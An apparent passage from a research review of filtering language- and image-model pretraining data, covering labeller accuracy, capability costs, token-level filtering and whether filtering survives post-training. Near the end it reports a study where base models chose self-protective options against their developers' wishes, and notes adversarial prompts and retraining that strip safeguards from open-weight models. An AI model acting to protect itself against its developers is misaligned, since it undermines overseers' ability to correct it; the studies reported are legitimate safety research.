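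The crowd workers had labeled 7.6 percent of 1.25 million comments toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, flagged 22 percent when given the same question and definitions. On a sample of about 61,000 comments, it flagged 65 percent of those the crowd considered toxic and 19 percent of the rest. By the crowd's standard, only about 22 percent of its flags were right. That is worse than in the invented example, even though toxic comments were more than seven times as common as in that example.

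Much of the excess comes from the word "you". Among comments that the crowd called harmless, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those with no "you" or related form such as "your", and 51 percent of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the rate rose only from 6 to 10 percent. Haiku labeled the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". To check whether the word itself was responsible, Yue and Vance rewrote harmless replies deep in a discussion in the third person. Haiku then flagged 19.5 percent of them, down from 28.4 percent.

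The usual remedies did not help. Even when the threshold was raised until each model flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, all seven models still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words three to five times as often as harmless comments with none. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased a distortion in its results, and extended reasoning increased it further.

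A distortion like that can change what counts as toxic for everyone who relies on the labeller. Replies address people more often the deeper they are in a discussion. Under Haiku's labels, toxicity therefore rises by about 0.9 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas under the crowd's labels it falls slightly. A researcher who checked only how often Haiku agrees with people would miss this, because an overall agreement score doesn't show where the errors fall. Yue and Vance prove that even labels that agree very closely with the crowd's could show a clear rise or a clear fall.

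When used on training data, such a filter might remove too much conversation, advice and argument, where people address each other, but nobody has shown this yet. Yue and Vance studied comments, and in dialogues between people and chatbots, Haiku flagged messages with "you" no more often than others. Their standard was also the crowd's opinion, which Xu and colleagues had found to be biased against African American English. We therefore can't tell from their study whether language models treat that dialect more fairly than the older classifiers did.

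A second study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), suggests that newer models keep some of the biases of older filters. It compared four pretraining filters, including C4's word list and Dolma's classifier, with three guardrails, which are language models that developers use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Two of the guardrails agreed moderately well with the word list, and less well with the other filters. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 44 percent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The word list flagged 77 and 49 percent. The other two guardrails also flagged a larger share of the sentences mentioning transgender people.

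Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately included many sentences on which the tools disagreed, so these percentages are not error rates for the web as a whole. Guardrails are also meant for chatbot messages, and a single sentence from a web page gives them little information.

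Better labellers have weakened the accuracy objection for some kinds of harm, but hardly at all for others. Inaccuracy is now a weak reason to keep pornography, because a model that reads the whole page recognises it well and it makes up a small share of the web. Inaccuracy is still a reasonable concern for hate and violence, where reporting and abuse look alike, and for any strict threshold. But it was never a good reason to ignore a label entirely, because a developer who distrusts the scores can still remove only the highest-scoring items, where the fewest harmless ones would be lost.

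Limits on computing may now restrict accuracy as much as the models do. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a filter that selects factual pages. A classifier with half a billion parameters rejected valuable text. One with 8 billion did better, but running it over the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 hours of GPU time. The developers first ran filters that needed less computing, tuned to let nearly everything relevant through. This kept about 95 percent of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the computing. A harm filter could work the same way, with a fast first stage that clears the great majority of harmless pages and a large model that judges only the doubtful ones.

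## What does filtering cost in capability?

Even a filter that made no mistakes could leave a developer with a worse model. Filtering reduces the supply of text, and a model trained on less text usually learns less. It can also remove knowledge that a neighbouring field needs, as when a filter against weapons information also removes some ordinary chemistry. And a model trained on little abusive text may be bad at recognising abuse, which was one of Meta's reasons for leaving Llama 2's data unfiltered. Developers can replace the missing text with other text, use a more precise filter to keep the chemistry, and either teach the model to recognise abuse in later training or use a separate model for that.

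### The study behind much of the belief in a cost

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) is the source of many of the numbers behind the belief that toxicity filtering harms a model. The researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from C4 and The Pile, varying the age, sources, quality and toxicity of the text. They used a copy of C4 that had not gone through the word filter. They scored every document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3.

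The team then tested each model in three ways. For question answering, they averaged its scores on 27 datasets covering subjects from Wikipedia articles to biomedicine. For detection, they trained it further on collections of labelled text and measured how reliably it ranked toxic texts above harmless ones. For toxic generation, they had it continue a set of prompts and counted how often Perspective scored the result at 0.5 or more. The table gives the results for C4 as percentage changes from the model trained on all the data.

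| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Question answering | Toxicity detection | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Any word on C4's list | 79% | – | −1.8 | −25.6 |
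| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

A developer who chose a threshold of 0.7 would cut toxic generation by about a quarter and lose between 1 and 2 percent on the other two measures. Results on the Pile showed the same pattern in detection and generation. The strictest filter there kept 60 percent of the data, lowered detection by 2.7 percent and cut toxic generation by 31 percent. In a shorter table in the 2024 conference version, Longpre and colleagues give the loss in question answering at a threshold of 0.5 as 2.7 percent, but their full results list that value for 0.3.

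The large drop in detection at 0.3 comes mostly from DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless messages that people wrote to trick classifiers. On its hardest round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where random guessing would score 50. On the other two collections, it fell by less than 2 points. So after some training, the strictly filtered model could still spot most ordinary abuse, but it was much worse at spotting disguised abuse.

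The inverse filter removed the least toxic 8 percent of C4. It gave the best detection scores in the toxicity experiments, and the team recommends it to anyone building a model for work on toxic text. It also improved question answering, which is harder to explain. Pages with almost no chance of containing an insult may include many product listings and similar dry text. If so, removing them would have raised the general quality of the data as well as its toxicity.

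The small differences in the table are uncertain because the team trained each model only once. They report two sets of detection scores for the model trained on all of C4, one beside the toxicity filters and one beside the quality filters. The scores are 91.2 and 93.1 on one collection, and 89.0 and 87.4 on another. If the same data can produce gaps of almost 2 points, a change of that size on a single collection could be chance. The steady decline from one threshold to the next, on both C4 and The Pile, is better evidence that filtering reduces capability.

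Longpre and colleagues advised developers to aim for good detection in pretraining and to reduce toxic output later by other means. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which describes an experiment with text from the forum 4chan, cites the losses Longpre's team found in detection and question answering as a reason to keep toxic data. Stranisci and Hardmeier also cite the loss in detection.

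### Toxic text or just less text?

Longpre and colleagues note that the loss in question answering may come simply from having less data, but they report no model trained on C4 with the same amount of text removed at random, which would have tested this directly. Their quality filters, which used a Google classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books, partly test it. Removing the lowest-quality 27 percent of C4 raised question answering by 1.2 percent, whereas removing the most toxic 24 percent lowered it by 2.0 percent. Even with more than half of the corpus removed by the quality filter, the model scored 0.7 percent above the one trained on unfiltered text. Removing the *highest*-quality 27 percent lowered the score by 3.1 percent, so the kind of text a filter removes matters more than the amount.

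Toxicity filters may reduce capability because they remove a lot of good writing. The most toxic documents in C4 were about two and a half times as long as the average, and the quality classifier rated them above the least toxic ones. In The Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content but also ranked high for quality. Removing all the books, only 7 percent of The Pile, lowered question-answering performance by 2.7 percent. C4's model lost as much under the strictest toxicity filter, which removed 39 percent of the data. Removing code and mathematics, 19 percent of The Pile, lowered question-answering performance by only 0.1 percent.

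A filter that deletes whole documents can remove an entire novel because of its offensive language. Dolma deleted individual sentences instead, and its stricter toxicity filter generally produced the better model. This shows that filtering doesn't have to reduce ordinary ability, but it doesn't prove that deleting sentences is better than deleting documents, because the two studies used different classifiers and tests.

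The filtered models in Longpre and colleagues' study probably trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered ones. The published settings give a single training length for models of this size, 88,064 steps with 4,096 sequences of up to 512 tokens, or about 185 billion tokens. C4 without its word filter has a little over 200 billion. Training on 61 percent of it for that long would have had to repeat some pages, so filtering reduced the variety of the training text.

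Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran the missing comparison on a very small scale in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained compact models on about 100 million words of material such as children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, in which 3.4 percent of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences slightly lowered scores on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered the scores just as much, but did less to reduce the model's preference for stereotypes. In another version, a language model rewrote the toxic sentences, much as the makers of Common Corpus had proposed, and the scores rose slightly. The scores in this experiment fell because text was missing, so a developer with other text to replace it could have avoided the drop. However, these models are far smaller than any chatbot, and the tests did not include question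 answering.

Spare text may become harder to find. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied training with plenty of computing power but little data. They trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the data many times where that helped. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better on the full sample than on any filtered version, including versions that kept 13 percent and 2.1 percent of the text. Large models even learned something from pages whose words the team had shuffled.

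The gain that Longpre and colleagues found from quality filtering may therefore hold only while computing power is the limiting factor. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would start to outperform training on a standard filtered version at around 10<sup>30</sup> operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. None of their filters targeted harmful content, and most safety filters remove far less text than theirs did. Only a few percent of Common Crawl is toxic, so even a developer training at that scale could use an accurate safety filter and keep nearly all of the text.

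### Filtering dangerous technical knowledge

Most knowledge that could help someone build a weapon belongs to a few technical fields, whereas toxic language appears in every kind of writing. The main worry about filtering out weapons knowledge is that the model could also lose related, harmless science. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic by removing information related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

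They first compared several ways to label documents, from matching a list of names to giving a large language model written instructions. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and reaches 1 if the labeller makes no mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over every document in the corpus would have taken too much computing, so the team used the small model.

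Chen and colleagues also tried Sonnet as a second check on the small model's labels. This should have combined low cost with high accuracy, but the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that the accuracy test was unrepresentative, because language models had written all the documents in it. The F1 scores are therefore weak evidence of how well either labeller works on real web pages. They also read samples of what the chosen filter had flagged and found the labels correct, which supports the filter's precision but doesn't show what it missed.

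The main experiment compared pairs of models trained from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The filtered data came from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples. The comparison therefore measures only the capability lost by removing particular knowledge, without the effect of training on less text.

On a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge, filtering lowered the score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the margin above guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. At the same threshold, the team found no significant drop on general exam questions, on chemistry and biology questions, or in predicting prose and code. Mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others. When the team made the filter too strict, chemistry and biology scores fell most.

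The experiment is reassuring about ordinary science, but the models were not very capable. Even the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing on the harmful questions, and a model at that level may know too little advanced science to show a loss of it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also reports only minor effects on general ability from filtering out knowledge related to biological threats, and *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports no systematic loss of picture quality when developers of image generators filter for safety.

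### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter that finds one dangerous paragraph in a useful page has to either delete the whole page or keep the paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) avoids this choice by filtering individual tokens. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep models from learning medicine without losing knowledge of biology.

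They made the labels in two stages. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, and picked out about 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word. Running this over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so in the second stage they trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to imitate the labels and used it on the training data.

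The team then had two ways to keep a model from learning the medical tokens. *Loss masking* leaves the tokens in the context, but training doesn't adjust the model for errors in predicting them. *Removal* also ignores those errors, and it replaces the tokens in the input with a placeholder. On a page about growing vegetables that briefly mentions salmonella, either method can drop the few words about disease and keep the text about gardening.

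Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to measure how much filtering reduced their capabilities. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, a model of the same size matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Both gaps grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores in other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not fall noticeably, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the field closest to medicine.

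Much of token filtering's advantage over document filtering comes from its precision. The team varied the share of tokens removed from 3 to 50 percent, and for the same loss of capability in medicine, token filtering always reduced capability in biology less than document filtering did. Labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by training a larger model and lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more tokens, but stricter filtering also made the models worse at everything else.

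Filtering out one field can do almost no damage to a neighbouring field when the two are clearly separated. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed virus proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. Filtering changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008 at any size, but it changed the loss on virus proteins by about 0.4 at 650 million parameters.

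The difference grew with model size. As unfiltered models got larger, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations. Filtered models made 99 percent of that improvement on non-virus proteins but only 36 percent on virus proteins. Proteins are a favourable case for filtering because a public database records which organisms they come from, while there is no sharp line between dangerous and ordinary chemistry. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also reports that filtering scales well for language models.

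### Recognising what the filter removed

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that knows no medicine can still recognise that a question is medical. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate medical tokens from others. It worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. But it was clearly worse on the filtered models at separating neurology from infectious disease.

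Rathi and Radford explain why this result differs from the loss in toxicity detection. A model without medical training only has to detect that a text is unfamiliar. Toxic messages mostly consist of words that appear often in the harmless text a model was trained on, so the model needs examples to tell how the writer is using them.

Some uses only require a model to recognise a subject, such as refusing all questions about it. The team trained chat versions of the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. A developer who wants a model to decline a whole subject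 can therefore filter that subject out, if the filter is precise. A company that needs a model to judge *how* dangerous a text is can't rely on this approach.

### The costs by kind of label

| Label | Less text | Related knowledge | Recognising the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | up to 2.7% lower question answering, though lost good writing may explain part of it | not measured separately | 0.7% to 5.2% lower on C4, depending on the threshold |
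| Dangerous technical knowledge | excluded by giving both models equal data | no significant drop in chemistry or biology; a slight drop in biology with medicine as a stand-in | whole field still recognisable, subfields much less so |
| Sexual content in text | not measured separately | not measured | 1.8% lower with C4's word list, which also covers other words |

The gap in the last row is a problem because developers filter pornography more often than anything else. The closest evidence comes from C4's word list, but that list also removes many harmless pages, so a filter that removes only pornography should reduce capability less.

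Loss of capability is a good argument against strict toxicity filters but a weak one against moderate ones. At a threshold of 0.9, Longpre and colleagues' models lost less than 1 percent in question answering and toxicity detection, and produced 9 percent less toxic text. With a milder filter, at 0.95, the models lost almost no capability but didn't produce less toxic text either. These results give no reason to think that Llama 2 would have been noticeably weaker if Meta had removed the few documents it flagged. But the largest model in any of the toxicity experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the largest Llama 2, so we can only guess how much capability a leading model would lose.

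## Does filtering make the finished model safer?

Welbl et al. and Longpre et al. found that filtering out toxic text makes a base model less toxic. But most people use a model only after post-training. If post-training works just as well on an unfiltered model, filtering is wasted effort. Filtering might even do harm, since Meta reported that Llama 2 needed fewer safety examples because its training data still contained toxic text. Experiments on toxic text, unsafe images and dangerous scientific knowledge have tested whether filtering makes a model safer after post-training, with different results.

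### Adding 4chan to clean text

For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, four Harvard researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 and mixed in posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. The 4chan text made up 0 to 25 percent of the mixture, in steps of 5 percentage points. Every model got the same amount of clean text from C4, and the team trained each mixture twice.

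The idea behind the experiment concerns how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap, and pushing the model along one of them also disturbs others. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of concept *i*, with length 1, the team measures its overlap as

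*E<sub>i</sub>* = max<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> |*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*|.

The researchers measured how much a concept overlaps with others on a scale from 0, for a concept independent of all others, to 1, for a concept that coincides with another. In a toy network with 12 patterns and only 4 dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. The researchers suspected that toxicity is a rare pattern of this kind in a filtered corpus.

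They then looked for the effect in the larger models with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, small components that pass information between words, to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25 percent 4chan data than in the model trained on none. But the 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes. Those heads matter for steering, the team's main method of making a model less toxic, which shifts the activity of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from toxicity while the model writes.

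The table compares the model trained without 4chan data to the one trained on data that was 10 percent 4chan. Toxicity is the Perspective score, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
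| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

A base model reproduces patterns in its training data, so the 4chan posts made it more toxic. The same posts gave it a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to suppress. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10 percent of the training data. At higher proportions it rose again, but it stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan. The team warns that 10 percent suits their small models and that other developers would have to find their own figure.

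General ability hardly changed as the share of 4chan in the training data rose. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 percent, scores were 31.2 percent with no 4chan, 32.8 percent when it made up 20 percent of the data, and 31.4 percent when it made up 25 percent. The average over eight other tests was 0.51 or 0.52 at every proportion.

How much the 4chan text helped depended on the method. With ordinary training on example answers, it lowered toxicity by less than 2 points. With steering, it gave much larger gains on ToxiGen, but not always on the team's other set of prompts. There, medium steering brought the 4chan model to a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering brought the clean model to 13.3 at about the same loss. Neither model was safe against deliberate attacks. Prompts optimised to produce harmful answers succeeded 46 percent of the time on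 the strongly steered clean model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan model. Steering also works only while someone applies it, so anyone who downloads the 4chan model and doesn't steer it gets the more toxic of the two.

The experiment is weaker evidence against filtering than the paper's title suggests, because the team didn't compare filtered with unfiltered web text. C4 had already gone through a word filter, though Mendu and colleagues found about 2 percent of its pages toxic. The smallest amount of concentrated abuse the team added, 5 percent, is far more than the 0.2 percent of documents that Meta flagged and kept in Llama 2's training data. The results therefore support Meta's general argument that exposure to toxic text can make later training more effective, but they don't show that such a small amount would have this effect. The models were also very small by current standards and were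 trained on at most 26 billion tokens.

### Unsafe images in measured doses

*No Safe Dose* trained the same image generator many times and changed only the training pictures. The original set had 7.94 million pictures made by other image generators. A safety classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2 percent, in nine categories such as nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. One training set left out the flagged pictures, others repeated them to raise their share, and some were smaller. Each finished model made 1,000 pictures from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which were meant to draw out unsafe content.

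| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| about 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| about 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| about 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
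| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |

Models trained on more unsafe pictures produced more of them, but only in response to adversarial prompts. With harmless prompts, about 1 percent of the outputs counted as unsafe whatever the training data. The effect can occur in real use, since many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. A set of 1,000 harmless prompts could also miss a narrow association like the one Schramowski found between "Japanese body" and nudity.

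The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. A model trained on 8 million pictures, 96,000 of them unsafe, produced unsafe outputs 20.6 percent of the time. With the same 96,000 in a collection of 1 million, the rate was 26.2 percent. When the unsafe share stayed at 1.2 percent, shrinking the collection from 8 million to 1 million made no significant difference. The rate rose when the collection had only 100,000 pictures, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety.

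This makes sense because each model trained on 100,000 batches of 256 pictures, or 25.6 million views. If 1.2 percent of the collection is unsafe, about 310,000 of those views are of unsafe pictures, whether the collection holds 1 million pictures or 8 million. If 9.6 percent is unsafe, about 2.5 million are.

The number of unsafe views could therefore be the real cause. To check, the researchers trained another model on a collection with a 0.6 percent unsafe share for twice as long, so that it too had about 307,000 unsafe views. Its rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent as the views doubled, still below the 1.2 percent model's 20.0 percent on the same prompts. This points to the share as the cause, but the gap is small and comes from a single training run.

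The effect also levels off. The researchers fitted a curve to the results, with *p* as the percentage of unsafe training pictures and *q* as the percentage of unsafe outputs:

*q* = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*<sup>1.16</sup> / (1.2<sup>1.16</sup> + *p*<sup>1.16</sup>).

At *p* = 1.2, the level in the original collection, the fraction is one half, so half of the possible harm has already occurred. Reducing the unsafe share from 9.6 to 5 percent lowered the output rate by less than 1 point, while removing the last 1.2 percent lowered it by 4. The curve's exact shape is uncertain because it has four adjustable numbers and fits only seven measurements. But if other image generators behave similarly, a filter that leaves a collection with a few percent unsafe pictures achieves little.

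Unsafe training pictures affected the model's outputs much more in some categories than in others. Weapons made up 37.5 percent of the flagged training pictures but accounted for only 0.8 points of the total rise in unsafe outputs, while nudity made up 27.9 percent and accounted for 2.4 points. Nudity and sexual content in the outputs followed the training data most closely, and hate and self-harm showed no significant trend. LAION's score detects only sexual content, so it covers the categories where this experiment found filtering most effective.

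### What the image filter could not remove

The model trained without any flagged pictures still produced 16.6 percent unsafe outputs. LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe pictures, so the team tried a much stricter filter, keeping only pictures that four classifiers all labeled safe. This removed another 14.7 percent of the collection but lowered the unsafe rate only to 13.6 percent. A model trained on 1.5 million real web images, filtered with LlavaGuard, produced 23.1 percent unsafe outputs, so the synthetic training pictures weren't the cause either.

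Replacing the text encoder with one trained to ignore unsafe content lowered the rate of unsafe outputs from 16.6 to 9.6 percent. The researchers suspect that most of the remaining unsafe outputs occur because the image generator can combine safe elements into an unsafe picture. The filtered model's rate ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 percent depending on which of the four classifiers was used. With all four, unsafe outputs increased when the training data contained more unsafe pictures.

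The filter had almost no effect on picture quality. FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), was 28.1 with full filtering and 27.9 without. Scores for how well pictures matched their captions and appealed to people also barely changed. These results don't contradict Stability AI's complaint that its own filter made people harder to draw, because that filter was much stricter than this one, which removed only 1.2 percent of the collection.

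The benefit shrank when the team trained the models further on about 3,000 attractive pictures, as a developer might do to improve a model's style. All four classifiers had labeled every one of these pictures safe.

| Unsafe share in pretraining | Unsafe outputs before | Unsafe outputs after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 points |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 points |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 points |
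| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 points |

After fine-tuning, the filtered model was still the safest, but its advantage over the model trained on the original collection fell from 4 points to 1.3. The remaining gap could be chance, because the filtered model's own rate before fine-tuning varied by several points when the team repeated its training or image generation with different random numbers. The advantage before fine-tuning held up across five training runs, in which the filtered model averaged 17.7 percent and the model trained on the original collection averaged 21.8 percent. The researchers think the extra training made the models more capable and realistic in general, including at drawing unsafe scenes. A developer who filters pretraining data therefore needs to test the model again after every later stage.

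### Leaving out dangerous science

The strongest case for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It tested whether a model would stay ignorant of biology that could help someone build a weapon if its training data left that biology out. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without such text, and replaced what they removed so that every model trained on the same amount. As a precaution, they tested the models' knowledge of related but less sensitive biology.

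Their filter first looked for about 6,000 technical terms and flagged any document containing at least two. The strong version removed all flagged documents, between 8 and 9.5 percent of the total. The weak version did the same for most of pretraining, but in the last stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Even when the team used the classifier throughout, the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

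| Test (percent correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, choosing among four answers | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Sensitive biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
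| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Guessing gives about 25 percent on both biology tests, so the filtered models were close to guessing when they had to judge each answer separately. They did better when they could compare the answers, though some of that improvement may come from clues in the answer choices rather than knowledge of biology. The team had already dropped 405 questions from the multiple-choice test because three other models could answer them without seeing the question. Scores on ordinary tests barely fell, and the model trained with the weak filter averaged slightly higher than the unfiltered model.

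The filter's effect also lasted. The researchers trained the models further on the kind of text they had removed, for much longer than earlier studies of such safeguards had. All the models learned from it, but the filtered ones still knew less than the unfiltered one. A safeguard added after pretraining, which disrupts the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up, failed much sooner. It failed even after further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which did not teach the filtered models the removed material. Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models resisted retraining about ten times better than models treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

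Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. The protection is therefore weaker in a product that can search the web. In its account of the work, EleutherAI points out that a company running a model on its own servers could make use of this by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. Enough retraining on good data would also restore the missing knowledge, though collecting that data takes money and expertise. Even the unfiltered model was much less capable than leading models, so the experiment can't show how well a far more capable model could work out the missing facts from related science.

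### Knowledge and tendencies

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* gave lasting protection, but filters for toxic text had not. The paper suggests this is because filtering durably removes knowledge but not tendencies. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a model that never sees those documents is likely to lack it, but being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. The paper also tested small models from a project called Safety Pretraining. Filtering for harmful text gave them little protection against retraining and made them easier to mislead with examples in the prompt.

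The 4chan experiment fits this explanation. The model trained only on C4 still wrote toxic text, and the team's steps after pretraining affected its toxicity more than leaving out 4chan did. The image experiment fits only in part. Nudity responded more to filtering than humiliation did, which fits because drawing a naked body takes visual knowledge, while a picture's power to humiliate depends on its context. But 2.7 percent of the filtered model's pictures still counted as unsafe for nudity, compared with 4.5 percent without the filter. Training on harmless pictures also made the filtered image model less safe, whereas training on harmless text did not restore the filtered language models' knowledge of biology.

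The effect of filtering may depend more on whether a model can assemble the harmful output from what remains in the data. Most insults consist of common words, and a violent scene can consist of people and objects that are harmless separately. An advanced laboratory procedure is much harder to reconstruct from unrelated text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) similarly argues that language models can produce unsafe behaviour by combining and generalising from entirely safe pretraining text. This would also help explain why filtering works less well for a narrow topic within a science, since the rest of that science stays in the data.

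Filtering can still change a tendency in a base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models and asked the models how an AI assistant would act in various dilemmas. The filtered base model chose the harmful option, such as protecting itself against its developers' wishes, 31 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the unfiltered one. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI to the unfiltered data lowered the figure to 9 percent, and combining these documents with filtering gave similar results, so adding good examples may change tendencies more than removing bad ones. A model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI was worse than the unfiltered one before post-training but better afterward, much like the models trained on 4chan.

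Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion from a wider range of studies in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They think filtering out whole fields of science can build durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity or narrow scientific topics does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* study, so their review does not independently confirm its findings. The review cites a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results depend heavily on how a developer filters the data, which is hard to check because developers often don't publish how much they removed.

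Later training is also more reliable when the developer controls the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep its safeguards in place and watch for misuse. Once it releases the weights, users can train the safeguards away, and Casper and colleagues report that people have done this to thousands of open-weight language models. Skipping a filter for dangerous knowledge is therefore riskiest in an open-weight model. If the developer hosts the model, skipping a filter for mild toxicity is easier to defend.

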